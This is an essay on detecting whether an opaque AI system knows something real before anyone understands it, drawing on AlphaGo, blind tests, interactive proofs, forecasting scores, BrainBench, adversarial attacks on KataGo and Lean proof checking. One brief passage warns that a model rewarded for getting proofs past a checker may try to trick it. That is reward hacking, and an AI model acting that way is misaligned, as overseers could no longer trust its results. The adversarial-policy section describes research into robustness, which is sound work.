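# How to Tell That an Opaque AI System Knows Something Real Before Anyone Understands What It Knows

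## What it means to detect knowledge without reading it

An AI system can outperform every human expert at a task while nobody, including its builders, can say what it has learned. People can see the inputs and outputs of such an opaque system, and perhaps the numbers inside it, but do not understand how it gets from one to the other. An overseer, meaning anyone who has to decide how far to rely on the system, first has to determine whether it has real knowledge or only luck, a leaked answer, or a cue that happens to work on the test. Saying that the knowledge is there, without saying what it is, is an existence claim. Good evidence for such a claim can appear long before an explanation does. The best-known case is a single move in a game of Go.

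### Move 37

On 10 March 2016, in Seoul, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played the second of five games against Lee Sedol, who held 18 world titles. AlphaGo's move 37 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally against an enemy stone to press it toward the edge of the board. AlphaGo played it on the fifth line from the edge. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand stories about surprising AI behaviour, quotes David Silver, who was in Seoul with DeepMind's team, as saying that Go players learn from a very young age that a shoulder hit belongs on the third or fourth line.

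According to the blog post *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* (2016), Michael Redmond, the professional commenting live, thought the move was a transmission error. Silver remembers players suspecting that the person placing AlphaGo's stones had misplaced one. The people who had made AlphaGo were hardly better able to explain the move. Lucas Baker, who was narrating the match for colleagues in DeepMind's London office, stopped, taken aback. Marc Lanctot, who had helped build the program, recalls that many people in the room could not explain the move and spent the next hour or two discussing what the plan might be.

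The theory that the operator had misplaced the stone was sensible, and people could test it without understanding the move. A misplaced stone should hurt the side that plays it, but AlphaGo won, and Lee said afterwards that he had never felt he was leading. This is weak evidence about one stone in a game of 211 moves, since a strong player can win despite a blunder. The American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016) reports slightly better evidence from DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis. He told the press that AlphaGo's own estimate had indicated a win from the midway point, while the professional commentators could not tell who was ahead. The estimate proved correct, but it was only one estimate, and Hassabis disclosed it after the game.

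The most direct check came three years later, when KataGo, a Go program from a different developer, analyzed the game for the site AI Sensei. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would have made one exchange of moves first and then played the same stone. KataGo also learned by playing against itself, so the two programs may share some mistakes. Still, this check tests the move itself, not just the game's result, and nobody needed a theory of why the move is good to run it.

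### Three questions that people run together

The existence question is whether the system knows something, the novelty question is whether that knowledge is new to people, and the content question is what the knowledge is. Evidence for an answer to one of these questions is often not evidence about the others.

After the match, Google put the chance that a human would have played move 37 at 1 in 10,000. This often-quoted figure is relevant to whether the move was novel, but not to whether there was any knowledge behind it. An absurd move would have been just as improbable, and the theory that the operator had misplaced the stone also predicted an improbable move. The figure doesn't settle the question of novelty either, because Google gave the same odds for move 78 in the fourth game, which Lee played in his only win of the match.

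AI systems often learn real things that people already know. Silver describes how AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned without human games, rediscovered the joseki during 40 days of training. These are corner sequences that human players had refined over many centuries. The program then began to drop some of them in favour of its own sequences, which human professionals now study.

Sometimes a system discovers where to use a move that everybody has already seen. Libratus, a poker program that beat top professionals in 2017, often bet thousands of dollars into a pot of one or two hundred. Noam Brown, who led the work, explains in the same collection that good players knew about such overbets but had ignored them because bad players made them for no reason. Libratus had found the right spots for the bet and the right mix of hands to make it with, which the good players had not.

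Working out what a system knows usually takes longer than establishing that it knows something real or that its knowledge is new. It is therefore useful to test first whether the knowledge exists, and then, where possible, whether it is new, using tests that do not depend on an explanation. An overseer who insisted on first understanding what the system knew would have had to dismiss AlphaGo's move 37 as a mistake. Treating surprise as a sign of depth would not solve the problem, because mistakes would then also count as discoveries.

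### A working definition, and a map

Knowledge here means information that improves performance on unseen cases of a task. This is close to the definition in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), a study of a chess program. The paper defines knowledge as information that helps to solve a task, and a concept as a unit of knowledge. For example, someone who has grasped the concept of a beak can find the beak on a bird. Requiring unseen cases excludes a list of memorised answers, and requiring improvement means that there must be something to compare performance with. The definition does not require belief, awareness or the ability to explain oneself, and some philosophers will think this leaves out everything interesting. But it allows a test to determine whether a system has knowledge.

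High performance alone does not quite meet the definition. Schut and colleagues list three ways a machine might surpass people: computing power, new ways of reasoning over existing knowledge, and knowledge that people do not have. They set the first aside and treat the other two together. AlphaGo combined neural networks with a search through possible continuations, so we can't tell from a win alone how much came from the networks' learned judgement and how much from examining more positions than a person could. Switching the search off and testing the networks' first choices partly answers this.

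The same authors use two sets to separate new knowledge from shared knowledge. M is everything the machine knows, including the capabilities that come from that knowledge, and H is the same for people. The overlap, M∩H, is what both know, H−M is what only people know, and M−H is what only the machine knows, such as move 37. They complain that research on the insides of AI systems has mostly tried to fit M into the overlap, because researchers look for concepts they already have. Their own attempt to find concepts in M−H and teach them to four chess grandmasters is the fullest experiment of its kind so far.

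H changes over time. Silver says that the fifth-line shoulder hit is now part of human Go knowledge, and Google DeepMind (2017) quotes the professional Zhou Ruiyang as saying that after AlphaGo, "no move is impossible to play anymore". So move 37, as a move worth considering, is no longer in M−H. But whatever in AlphaGo's networks picked this point on this board may well still be in M−H.

### Can there be a pattern that nobody can state?

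An existence claim assumes that a regularity can be real before anyone has described it. Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) is the classic defence of that assumption. Dennett was asking whether beliefs are real, and he used the example of a picture made of 900 black and white dots, in which runs of ten black dots alternate with runs of ten white ones to form five black bars. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, while sending the rule takes far fewer.

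If random noise changes some of the dots, the sender can transmit the rule and then list the exceptions. Identifying one dot among 900 takes about ten bits, so listing thirty exceptions takes about 300 bits, and the message is still much shorter than the full listing. More noise makes the list longer, and in the noisiest of Dennett's six pictures the list cancels the whole saving. That picture looks like random dots, although the same program printed it. Dennett does not say that the bars are still there. By his criterion, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot listing, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

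Dennett points out that if a slightly noisy picture is rewritten as a string of hexadecimal digits, a human reader would struggle to tell it from a random string, even though all the regularity is still there. Creatures with other senses or interests might notice patterns that we miss. He adds that replacing a picture with a short name, such as "F", doesn't count as a shorter description, because a fair system of names has to cover every possible picture of 900 dots, and the names would then need 900 bits.

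Dennett ties the criterion to prediction with a story about two gamblers, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a crude pattern and allows for many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones regards as noise, works harder and errs less. Both get rich. An onlooker who understood neither method could still tell from their winnings that each of them had hold of something, and an overseer is in much the position of that onlooker. (The bit-counting has a practical descendant too, in measurements of code length.)

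McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, argues that compression is a poor guide to what the world contains. One can subtract any pattern from a set of data and call the remainder noise, so there are infinitely many ways to split the data into pattern and noise. Which split gives the shortest description depends on the noise as well as on the pattern. Suppose that a real cause leaves pattern P in the data, that the data also contain a bogus pattern Q that nothing caused, and that P compresses the data better. An experimenter could leave the real cause unchanged and alter the other influences on the data until the bogus pattern Q compresses them better than P. McAllister concludes that nothing distinguishes real patterns from the rest and that all patterns have an equal claim to be real. He also rejects prediction as a test, because if a pattern fits new data worse than old, we have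 only learned that its noise level is higher than we had thought.

Part of this objection doesn't apply to Dennett, who never required the shortest description, only one shorter than the dot-by-dot listing. P and Q could both pass. But an experimenter could add noise until P no longer shortens the description, as happened with the bars in the last picture. A real cause may therefore leave no compressible trace in the data at hand, so part of the worry remains. The argument against prediction is less of a threat to an overseer. McAllister wants a distinction between real and unreal patterns that doesn't depend on human purposes, but an overseer has a task chosen in advance and wants to know which patterns stay accurate on new cases.

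### Some vocabulary for networks and tests

A network might predict from photographs which seeds will sprout. Such a network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies them by weights fixed in training, adds up the results and passes on a new number, its activation. For one photograph, a very small layer might produce the activations 0.2, 1.7 and 0.0. That list is the network's representation of the photograph at that layer. In a real network, the list has hundreds or thousands of entries.

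A probe is a small model trained to predict a property from such a list. To predict whether the seed is heavy, a probe with the weights 1, 2 and −1 would turn the activations above into 0.2 + 3.4 − 0.0 = 3.6, and it might guess "heavy" for any total over 3. If the guesses are accurate on new photographs, the representation contains information about weight, but this doesn't show whether the network uses that information. Somebody also had to weigh the seeds to train the probe, so probes of this kind find only properties that people can already label.

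The weights of a probe also define a direction in the space of activations. Researchers call such a direction a concept vector when they take it to represent one concept. Schut and colleagues admit that matching concepts to directions is a strong assumption. They cite considerable evidence for it, but grant that they may overlook concepts with a more complex form.

Held-out data are cases that the researcher keeps out of training. With photographs of 1,000 seeds, the researcher might train a network on 800 and test it on the other 200. A network that had only memorised the 800 photographs would do well on those but no better than chance on the other 200.

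The baseline is the score to expect from a system that knows nothing of interest. If half of the 200 test seeds sprout, coin-flipping gets about 100 right. If nine in ten sprout, a system that always answers "yes" gets 180 right, so that score alone doesn't show that a system can tell which seeds will sprout.

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as good as the one observed if the network were performing only at baseline. Suppose that half the seeds sprout and the network gets 120 of the 200 right. Coin-flipping does that well about 3 times in 1,000, so p is about 0.003. If the network had got 12 right out of 20, the same 60 percent, p would be about 0.25, which is weak evidence that it knows anything. The p-value is not the probability that the network knows nothing. A small p-value also doesn't rule out a leak. If the photographer had put the good seeds on a blue tray,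 the network could get a tiny p-value even though it might have learned only to recognize the tray.

The baseline determines which question the test answers. Suppose gardeners who judge by seed size are right 58 percent of the time. Against that baseline, a score of 120 out of 200 has a p-value of about 0.3. The same result is therefore good evidence that the network has picked up something, but almost no evidence that it has picked up something gardeners don't know.

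### What the overseer can check, and when

All of these tests need right answers to score against, and an overseer's position depends mostly on when those answers arrive.

Sometimes a system's answer can be checked immediately. If a system gives two factors of a very large number, anyone can multiply them to confirm the answer. Finding the factors may have been very hard, but the check is quick and doesn't require trusting the system. One correct answer does not show that the system can produce another, so a claim about its knowledge needs support from more cases.

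More often the answer comes later. It takes two weeks to see whether the seeds sprout, and a prediction about a drug may have to wait years for a trial. The overseer can write the predictions down in advance and count how many come true, as long as the wait is bearable and nobody has to act in the meantime. AlphaGo made such a prediction when it estimated its chances in the middle of the second game, and the result came within a few hours.

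Sometimes a system's answer can never be checked directly. A system may propose a reading for the missing lines of an inscription that survives in no other copy, or estimate how a policy that a government rejected would have turned out. People then have to rely on indirect evidence, which is whether separately built systems agree or whether the same system does well on related questions that people can check. This is partly true of Move 37. The game had a result, but nobody has worked out perfect play on a full-sized board, so KataGo's analysis is only a second opinion on whether another move would have been better.

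## Blind tests and track records

When right answers exist, an overseer can hide them from the system, ask it for its own answers and count the matches. In *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea*, a text first published in 1935, the statistician Ronald Fisher (1956) worked out what such a count can establish, using the example of a lady who said she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first.

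### Eight cups of tea

The experimenter prepares eight cups, four with the milk poured first and four with the tea poured first, and serves them in random order. The lady knows that there are four of each kind and has to sort them into two groups. She could pick four cups one after another in 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 = 1,680 ways, but that counts each set of four 24 times, once for each order of picking, so there are 70 different sets. Someone with no ability to taste the difference would have a 1 in 70 chance of picking the right set.

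If she swaps one pair of cups, the result is much less impressive. There are 16 ways to do that and one way to sort every cup correctly, so a guesser does at least this well in 17 cases out of 70, or 24 percent. Fisher followed the convention of ignoring results that luck would produce more than 1 time in 20, so the lady has to sort all eight cups correctly to pass. With twelve cups, she could swap one pair and still pass, because only 37 of the 924 ways to choose six cups have at most one wrong, or 4 percent.

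The experimenter doesn't need a theory of taste for this, and the lady doesn't need to be able to say how she does it. Sorting every cup correctly is good evidence that she can tell them apart, but it is no evidence about whether she goes by temperature, fat or something else.

A perfect result can also be evidence of the wrong ability. Suppose only the milk-first cups contained sugar. Anyone who could taste sugar would split the cups correctly and only have to guess which group was which, so they would get a perfect result 35 times in 70. Fisher thought the experimenter could not prevent this by making the cups alike in every other respect, because nobody can list all the ways in which two cups differ. He proposed deciding by lot which cups get the milk first. Thick china may still influence the lady's choices, but it would match the right answers only by chance, which the 1 in 70 figure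 already takes into account. Randomising doesn't help when the extra difference is introduced along with the treatment, such as sugar added to every milk-first cup or a blue tray placed under all the good seeds.

Fisher also thought that one success was not enough. One-in-a-million coincidences do happen, so he wanted a procedure that would rarely fail to give a significant result. Suppose the lady takes the eight-cup test ten times and sorts the cups perfectly twice. She would do that well by luck less than 1 time in 100, so she has shown an ability despite failing eight times. But the calculation is worthless if she mentions only the successes.

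### How many questions are enough

When a system knows something but is still wrong much of the time, the number of test questions matters a great deal. On a test of 20 questions with two possible answers each, the pass mark has to be 15 to keep a guesser's chance of passing below 5 percent. A system that is right 60 percent of the time would reach 15 only about one time in eight, so the overseer would usually miss what it knows.

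With 150 questions, a guesser averages 75 and gets 86 or more about 4 percent of the time. The 60 percent system averages 90 and reaches 86 nearly four times in five. Statisticians call this chance of detecting a real ability the power of the test, and they often aim for 80 percent. The usual approximation for the number of questions is

n ≈ [(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 153,

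where 1.645 corresponds to the 5 percent risk of a lucky pass and 0.842 to the 80 percent power. Because the system's edge over chance is in the denominator and the whole expression is squared, halving the edge roughly quadruples the work. A system that is right 55 percent of the time needs about 620 questions, and one that is right 51 percent of the time needs about 15,500.

A higher baseline also increases the number of questions needed. Showing that the 60 percent system beats the gardeners' 58 percent would take about 3,750 questions, so it can take far more questions to show that knowledge is new than to show that it exists.

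### Twenty rounds with two graphs

An examiner can sometimes test an ability they lack. The standard example in computer science uses graphs, which are sets of dots with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the dots of one turns it into the other. A chain of four dots has three lines, and so does a star in which one dot is joined to three others. But the two are not isomorphic, because no dot in the chain is joined to three others.

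Larger graphs are harder to compare, since even 20 dots can be renamed in about 2.4 quintillion ways. Anyone who finds a renaming that works can show it to others, who can check it quickly. It is less obvious how to convince them that no renaming works. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson noted in *Proofs that yield nothing but their validity* (1991) that nobody knew an efficient way to prove this, and they supplied an interactive proof, in which a verifier with little computing power questions a powerful prover that it doesn't trust.

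In each round of the basic version, the verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs, renames that graph's dots at random and sends the prover the scrambled copy. The prover says which graph the copy came from, and the verifier checks the reply against the coin toss.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, a prover strong enough to compare them is right every time. If they are isomorphic, both graphs produce the same scrambled copies with the same probabilities, so the copy contains no information about the coin, and no amount of computing power can raise the prover's chances above one half. Twenty right answers in a row would then happen by luck 1 time in 2²⁰ (1,048,576).

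The verifier could not have compared the graphs itself, but it knows the right reply to each question because it chose the answer first and built the question from it. After twenty rounds it has excellent evidence that the graphs differ and that the prover can tell them apart, but it doesn't know how they differ. People can build some tests of AI systems in the same way, by altering something and asking the system to find the change. Unlike the graph test, those tests rarely come with a mathematical proof that the question contains no other cue to the answer.

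### What it means for a prover to know something

Cryptographers often need one party, the prover, to convince another that it knows a secret, such as a key. *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge* (Bellare and Goldreich, 1992) defines exactly what it means to know the secret. The prover knows it if an efficient program, called a knowledge extractor, could work out the secret by using the prover as a black box, sending it messages and reading its replies.

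One example uses two isomorphic graphs, G₁ and G₂. The prover claims to know a renaming of the vertices that turns one into the other. It makes a scrambled copy of G₁, called H, and sends it to the verifier. The verifier picks G₁ or G₂ at random and asks for a renaming that turns that graph into H. A prover that knows the original renaming can answer either request, but a cheat can prepare for only one, so it fails half the time.

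Unlike the verifier, the extractor can return the prover to the moment just after it sent H and make the other request. One reply gives the renaming from G₁ to H and the other gives the renaming from H to G₂, so combining them gives the secret renaming from G₁ to G₂. A prover that can answer both requests about the same H therefore has the secret in every sense that matters to the verifier.

The general definition uses two probabilities. The first, p, is the probability that the prover convinces the verifier. The second, κ, is the knowledge error, which is roughly the probability of convincing the verifier without knowing the secret, and here it is one half. Whenever p is greater than κ, the extractor must find the secret within an expected number of steps of at most

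|x|ᶜ / (p − κ),

where |x| is the length of the input and c is a constant. For a prover that succeeds 75 percent of the time, dividing by p − κ multiplies the bound by 4. For one that succeeds 51 percent of the time, it multiplies the bound by 100. Less convincing provers thus allow the extractor more time, but it must still succeed. Earlier definitions had required nothing when the prover's chance of success was too small, and Bellare and Goldreich objected that this left gaps in security arguments built on them. They also proved that repeating a protocol m times in sequence cuts the knowledge error to roughly κᵐ, which for twenty repetitions of the graph protocol is about one in a million.

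A companion paper, *Proving Computational Ability* (1992), moves from knowing a secret to being able to do a task, which is closer to testing AI. Any ability is relative to some range of problems, so the extractor has to use the prover to solve problems drawn from a stated distribution. The paper distinguishes the ability to solve some problem from the distribution, after drawing as many as needed, from the ability to solve the particular problem at hand. In both cases the verifier and the extractor may depend on the distribution, which the paper calls apparently inevitable.

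An overseer of an AI system can use much of this, because the definitions do not refer to the prover's inner workings and they specify the error rate that the prover has to beat. An overseer who has a copy of the model can even imitate the extractor by resetting the model to the same state and asking a different question.

The guarantee is harder to transfer because it depends on a precise description of what counts as the secret. Cryptographers have that description, so they can prove that any prover that passes often enough has the secret, whatever its design. Nobody has such a description of the skill of judging which seeds will sprout, so an extractor for that skill could run the system and copy its predictions. The overseer would then have the same answers as before and no better understanding of them.

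### Ratings and forecasts

An overseer can also use a track record, meaning the results that a system has built up over many games or predictions. The best-known way to summarise one is the Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess players. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where a win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. Equal players each expect 0.5. A player who is 200 points ahead expects 0.76, and one who is 400 points ahead expects 0.91. After the game, each rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is the actual score and K is a constant. With K at 20, a player rated 1,500 who beats one rated 1,700 gains about 15 points, whereas the favourite would have gained only about 5 for winning.

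So the rating is a running prediction of results, and every new game tests it. But the formula rates all players on a single scale, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, it predicts that A will beat C even more often.

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is a common measure of forecast accuracy. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't, so lower is better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80 percent chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. If such events happen 80 percent of the time, the average score is 0.16. A forecaster who claimed 99 percent for the same events would average about 0.20, a worse score because the forecasts were overconfident.

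A forecaster who always says 50 percent gets a Brier score of 0.25 without knowing anything. Where it rains on nine days out of ten, saying 90 percent every day scores 0.09, so that is the baseline to beat. The forecasts must also be recorded before the outcomes, and all of them must count, for the same reason that the lady tasting tea has to report her failures.

### BrainBench

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) compared AI systems with human specialists on a blind test called BrainBench. For each of 200 abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023, neuroscientists wrote a second version with the same background and methods but a different result, for instance by changing "decreases" to "increases" throughout or swapping the roles of two brain regions. Test-takers had to pick the real abstract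 from a pair. The human test-takers were 171 experts who had passed screening for expertise and attention.

The language models did not answer in words. The researchers measured each version's perplexity, which is how surprising a model finds a text, and counted the less surprising version as its choice. For a text of t tokens (words or pieces of words), perplexity is

PPL = exp(−(1/t) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)),

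where p is the probability that the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 2 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing between two equally likely tokens.

The models averaged 81.4 percent and the experts 63.4 percent. Counting only the answers from the fifth of experts who rated their expertise on an item highest raised the human score to 66.2 percent. Every model beat the human average. Guessing would almost never produce the models' average score, which is about 163 right out of 200. The models were also right more often when the difference in perplexity was larger, so their confidence helped predict whether they were right. The models dated from around 2023, and some with 7 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, did about as well as the larger ones.

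A model might have done well because the real abstracts were in its training data. To check this, the researchers compared each passage's perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts the text, with how much zlib, an ordinary compression program, could shrink it. If the model predicts a passage well even though it is hard to compress, it has probably memorised the passage. The Gettysburg Address fit this pattern, but the BrainBench items did not.

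That check could miss an abstract that a model had read. For models with known training data, scientific articles inside and outside the training set gave much the same values. Luo and colleagues think that models store such articles as general patterns. Their better evidence is that the human experts were also beaten by a small model trained from scratch on neuroscience papers, without preprints or any BrainBench items.

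When the models saw only the sentences with the altered result, their accuracy fell sharply, so they had evidently been using the background and methods as well. Some doubt remains about whether they were predicting experimental results or detecting slight inconsistencies in the edited text.

Items that were difficult for one model tended to be difficult for the others, with an average correlation of 0.75, but the correlation with the experts' difficulties was only 0.15. This suggests that the models relied on regularities that the experts don't use, although it doesn't identify them. A follow-up, *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), tested models trained on scientific text in reverse order. These also did very well on BrainBench, so the models didn't need to process text in the human reading direction to learn what they used.

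### Superhuman programs that lose to a weak player

KataGo, the program used for a second opinion on move 37, has a track record far beyond any human player's. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat it. This adversary learned by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could query KataGo's network about any position but had no access to its weights. Training the adversary took about 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo.

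The adversary won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. Visits measure how much a program searches before it plays, and at this setting KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on good home hardware, the adversary still won 72 percent of 50 games. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo's forecasts fail in these positions too, as it typically puts its chance of winning above 99 percent for most of such a game, often until one move before the capture.

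A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the game records and, without a computer's help, used it to win more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

In December 2022, KataGo's developer tried to repair the weakness by starting a small share of the program's training games from ring positions. The old adversary soon stopped winning, but it began winning again after further training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this repair and two other defences. For the first, they ran nine rounds of training KataGo against the latest adversary and then training a new adversary against KataGo. For the second, they replaced KataGo's type of network, which builds up information about the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision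 transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Source |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before any repair | 4,096 | 97.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| The same program | 10,000,000 | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more such training | 512 | 91% | Tseng and colleagues |
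| KataGo, May 2024, with further positions added | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% | Tseng and colleagues |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

The rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the amount of search differs and more search usually helps the defender. The adversary that won 81 percent of games at 512 visits won only 4 percent at 4,096, although another adversary beat the same program in 42 percent of games at 65,536. The 91 percent win rate came from a new trick in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing. All the other wins in the table came from some form of the ring.

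KataGo's ordinary record is still accurate. It beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the adversary, a cycle that no set of Elo ratings can represent. But the losses undermine a natural inference from that record, that KataGo knows how to tell whether a group of stones is safe. People who understand the ring attack can defend against all its variants about equally easily, while the repaired programs coped with the variants they had trained on and failed on others. The programs seem to have learned something narrower, which agrees with the human rule in the positions that normally come up.

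Other Go programs also have this weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, and human players have used the ring to beat several more. Programs that learn by playing against themselves can therefore share a blind spot, so AlphaGo and KataGo might both misjudge move 37.

Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. Years of ordinary games had hardly tested KataGo in the positions where it was weak. Beating known attacks was also poor evidence that it could withstand new ones. In the nine-round defence, each new version of KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95 percent of its games against its training adversary, but the final version still lost most of its games at 512 visits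 to an adversary it had not trained against.

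## Results that come with a machine-checkable proof

KataGo's record of wins covered only the positions that came up, whereas a mathematical proof covers every case. If a system produces a valid proof, its track record and the way it found the proof hardly matter.

Checking an answer is often far easier than finding it, as with the factors of a very large number. Suppose we want to know whether any three numbers in a list of 1,000 whole numbers, some of them negative, add up to zero. There are about 166 million ways to choose three, and even the clever method taught in algorithms classes takes on the order of a million steps. But if someone gives us −812, 305 and 507, two additions confirm that they add up to zero. These three numbers are a certificate, an object that lets others check a result without knowing how anyone found it. Anyone can check a certificate at any later time without access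 to the system that produced it, whereas in the interactive proofs about graphs, the verifier had to question the prover.

Showing that no three numbers in the list add up to zero takes an argument that covers all 166 million triples; pointing to a few entries isn't enough. Most theorems also need an argument that covers every case, so the certificate is a proof written in enough detail for a computer to check.

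### What a proof checker does

The best-known program for this purpose is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura created. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) dates it to 2013 and describes the problem it addresses as a "trust bottleneck": no mathematician can personally check every result their work relies on.

A Lean user writes a statement and its proof in a formal language. Suppose the statement is that the sum of two even numbers is even. By the definition of "even", the numbers are 2k and 2m, where k and m are whole numbers. The distributive law turns 2k + 2m into 2(k + m), which is twice a whole number, so the sum is even. Lean's core program, the kernel, checks that each step is a permitted use of a definition, an axiom or an earlier theorem. If the user had written 2(k − m) instead, the kernel would reject the proof, even though the theorem is true.

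*Lean* (2026), lecture notes by Freer and Subramanian from a course at MIT, describes Lean's design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The kernel applies the same rules whether the proof comes from a professor or a language model. AxiomProver, a system from the startup Axiom, relies on this design. According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), a model translates a problem into Lean and writes the proof, and a separate checker verifies every step.

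The kernel itself can have faults. Lean has had at least one soundness bug, a fault that could let a false proof through, according to the Xena project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A second checker from different programmers, such as Nanoda, makes it less likely that a bug goes unnoticed. A proof may also rely on an extra axiom that nobody agreed to, which is a risk because anything follows from a false axiom. Comparator, a tool listed on Lean's package directory, Reservoir, compares a submitted proof with a separately written statement and allows only the axioms on a short list. It can also run Nanoda.

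Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that how much of this is necessary depends on whether the proof comes from the user, someone the user trusts, or someone trying to trick the user. The last is the safe assumption for an opaque system whose developers may have rewarded it for getting proofs past the kernel.

### A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

Some certificates are so short that a proof checker is almost unnecessary. One example is the 2026 counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939.

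The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which take in n complex numbers and compute n new ones using only addition and multiplication. One such map sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). Its inverse, which sends (u, v) to (u − v², v), is also polynomial. The Jacobian of a map is the determinant of the n-by-n table of rates at which each output changes with each input. For the map above, it is 1 × 1 − 2y × 0 = 1.

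Wherever the Jacobian is nonzero, the map is locally invertible, so nearby inputs have different outputs. The conjecture was that if the Jacobian is the same nonzero number everywhere, the whole map has a polynomial inverse. No two inputs could then share an output, however far apart they were.

On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X that this is false. His wording survives in the title of Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. The announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the AI model Claude Fable with work leading to the map. With x, y and z as the inputs, its three outputs are

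(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),

2x − 3x²y − x³z.

Checking the counterexample takes two calculations. The first is the Jacobian, the determinant of a three-by-three table of derivatives. Every term that contains x, y or z cancels, leaving −2. This is tedious to work out by hand, but Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* verifies it with a little Mathematica code. The case where x and y are both zero is easy to check on paper, because the rows of the table are then (0, 0, 1), (3z, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 0), and the determinant is −2 for every z.

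The second calculation is to find different inputs that share an output. Terence Tao's blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) gives three: (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2). The map sends all three to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second point, 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2, so the first coordinate of the output is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. The other two coordinates come to zero by the same substitution. The map has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send one output back to three different inputs. Adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged extends the counterexample to every higher dimension.

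The map was harder to find than to check. Since its degree is seven, its Jacobian could have had degree 18, and about 1,300 coefficients had to vanish for it to be constant. Three general polynomials of degree seven in three variables have only 360 coefficients to adjust. Tao considers it highly unlikely that brute force would have found the map. Yet checks in Lean appeared on the day it was announced, and Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, date their check in Isabelle, another proof assistant, to the same day.

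### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with purported progress on 372 mathematical problems, and withdrew three the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, some to repair a proof and one to correct a citation. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he expected people to find more errors.

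About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, and Xena notes that the three withdrawn ones did not. This is weak evidence for Lean because it is a sample of one error, and an error placed at random would have been among the 55 percent without code more often than not. The better reason to trust the certified results is how the checker works. Its kernel rejects a step that depends on a wrong sign, whereas in an ordinary manuscript somebody has to notice it.

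Certified and uncertified results from the same model therefore need different treatment. An overseer can estimate the error rate of the uncertified ones by having experts read a sample, but any manuscript they haven't read might still be wrong. The reliability of a certified result doesn't depend on how the model did elsewhere.

Even so, the Lean code that comes with a paper does not always certify its main theorem. Of the 290 theorems with code, about 38 had code that did not even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. Xena's example is a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, whose code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. Proving the corollary is already impressive, but anyone who wants to rely on the main result still has to read its proof.

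Somebody also has to run the code, which can take a powerful computer even though checking a proof is easier than finding one. Anthropic asked the Xena post's writer to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which was 13 million lines long. His own computer ran out of memory, and he declined to vouch for anything until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The code compiled on that machine.

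### Whether the formal statement means what people think

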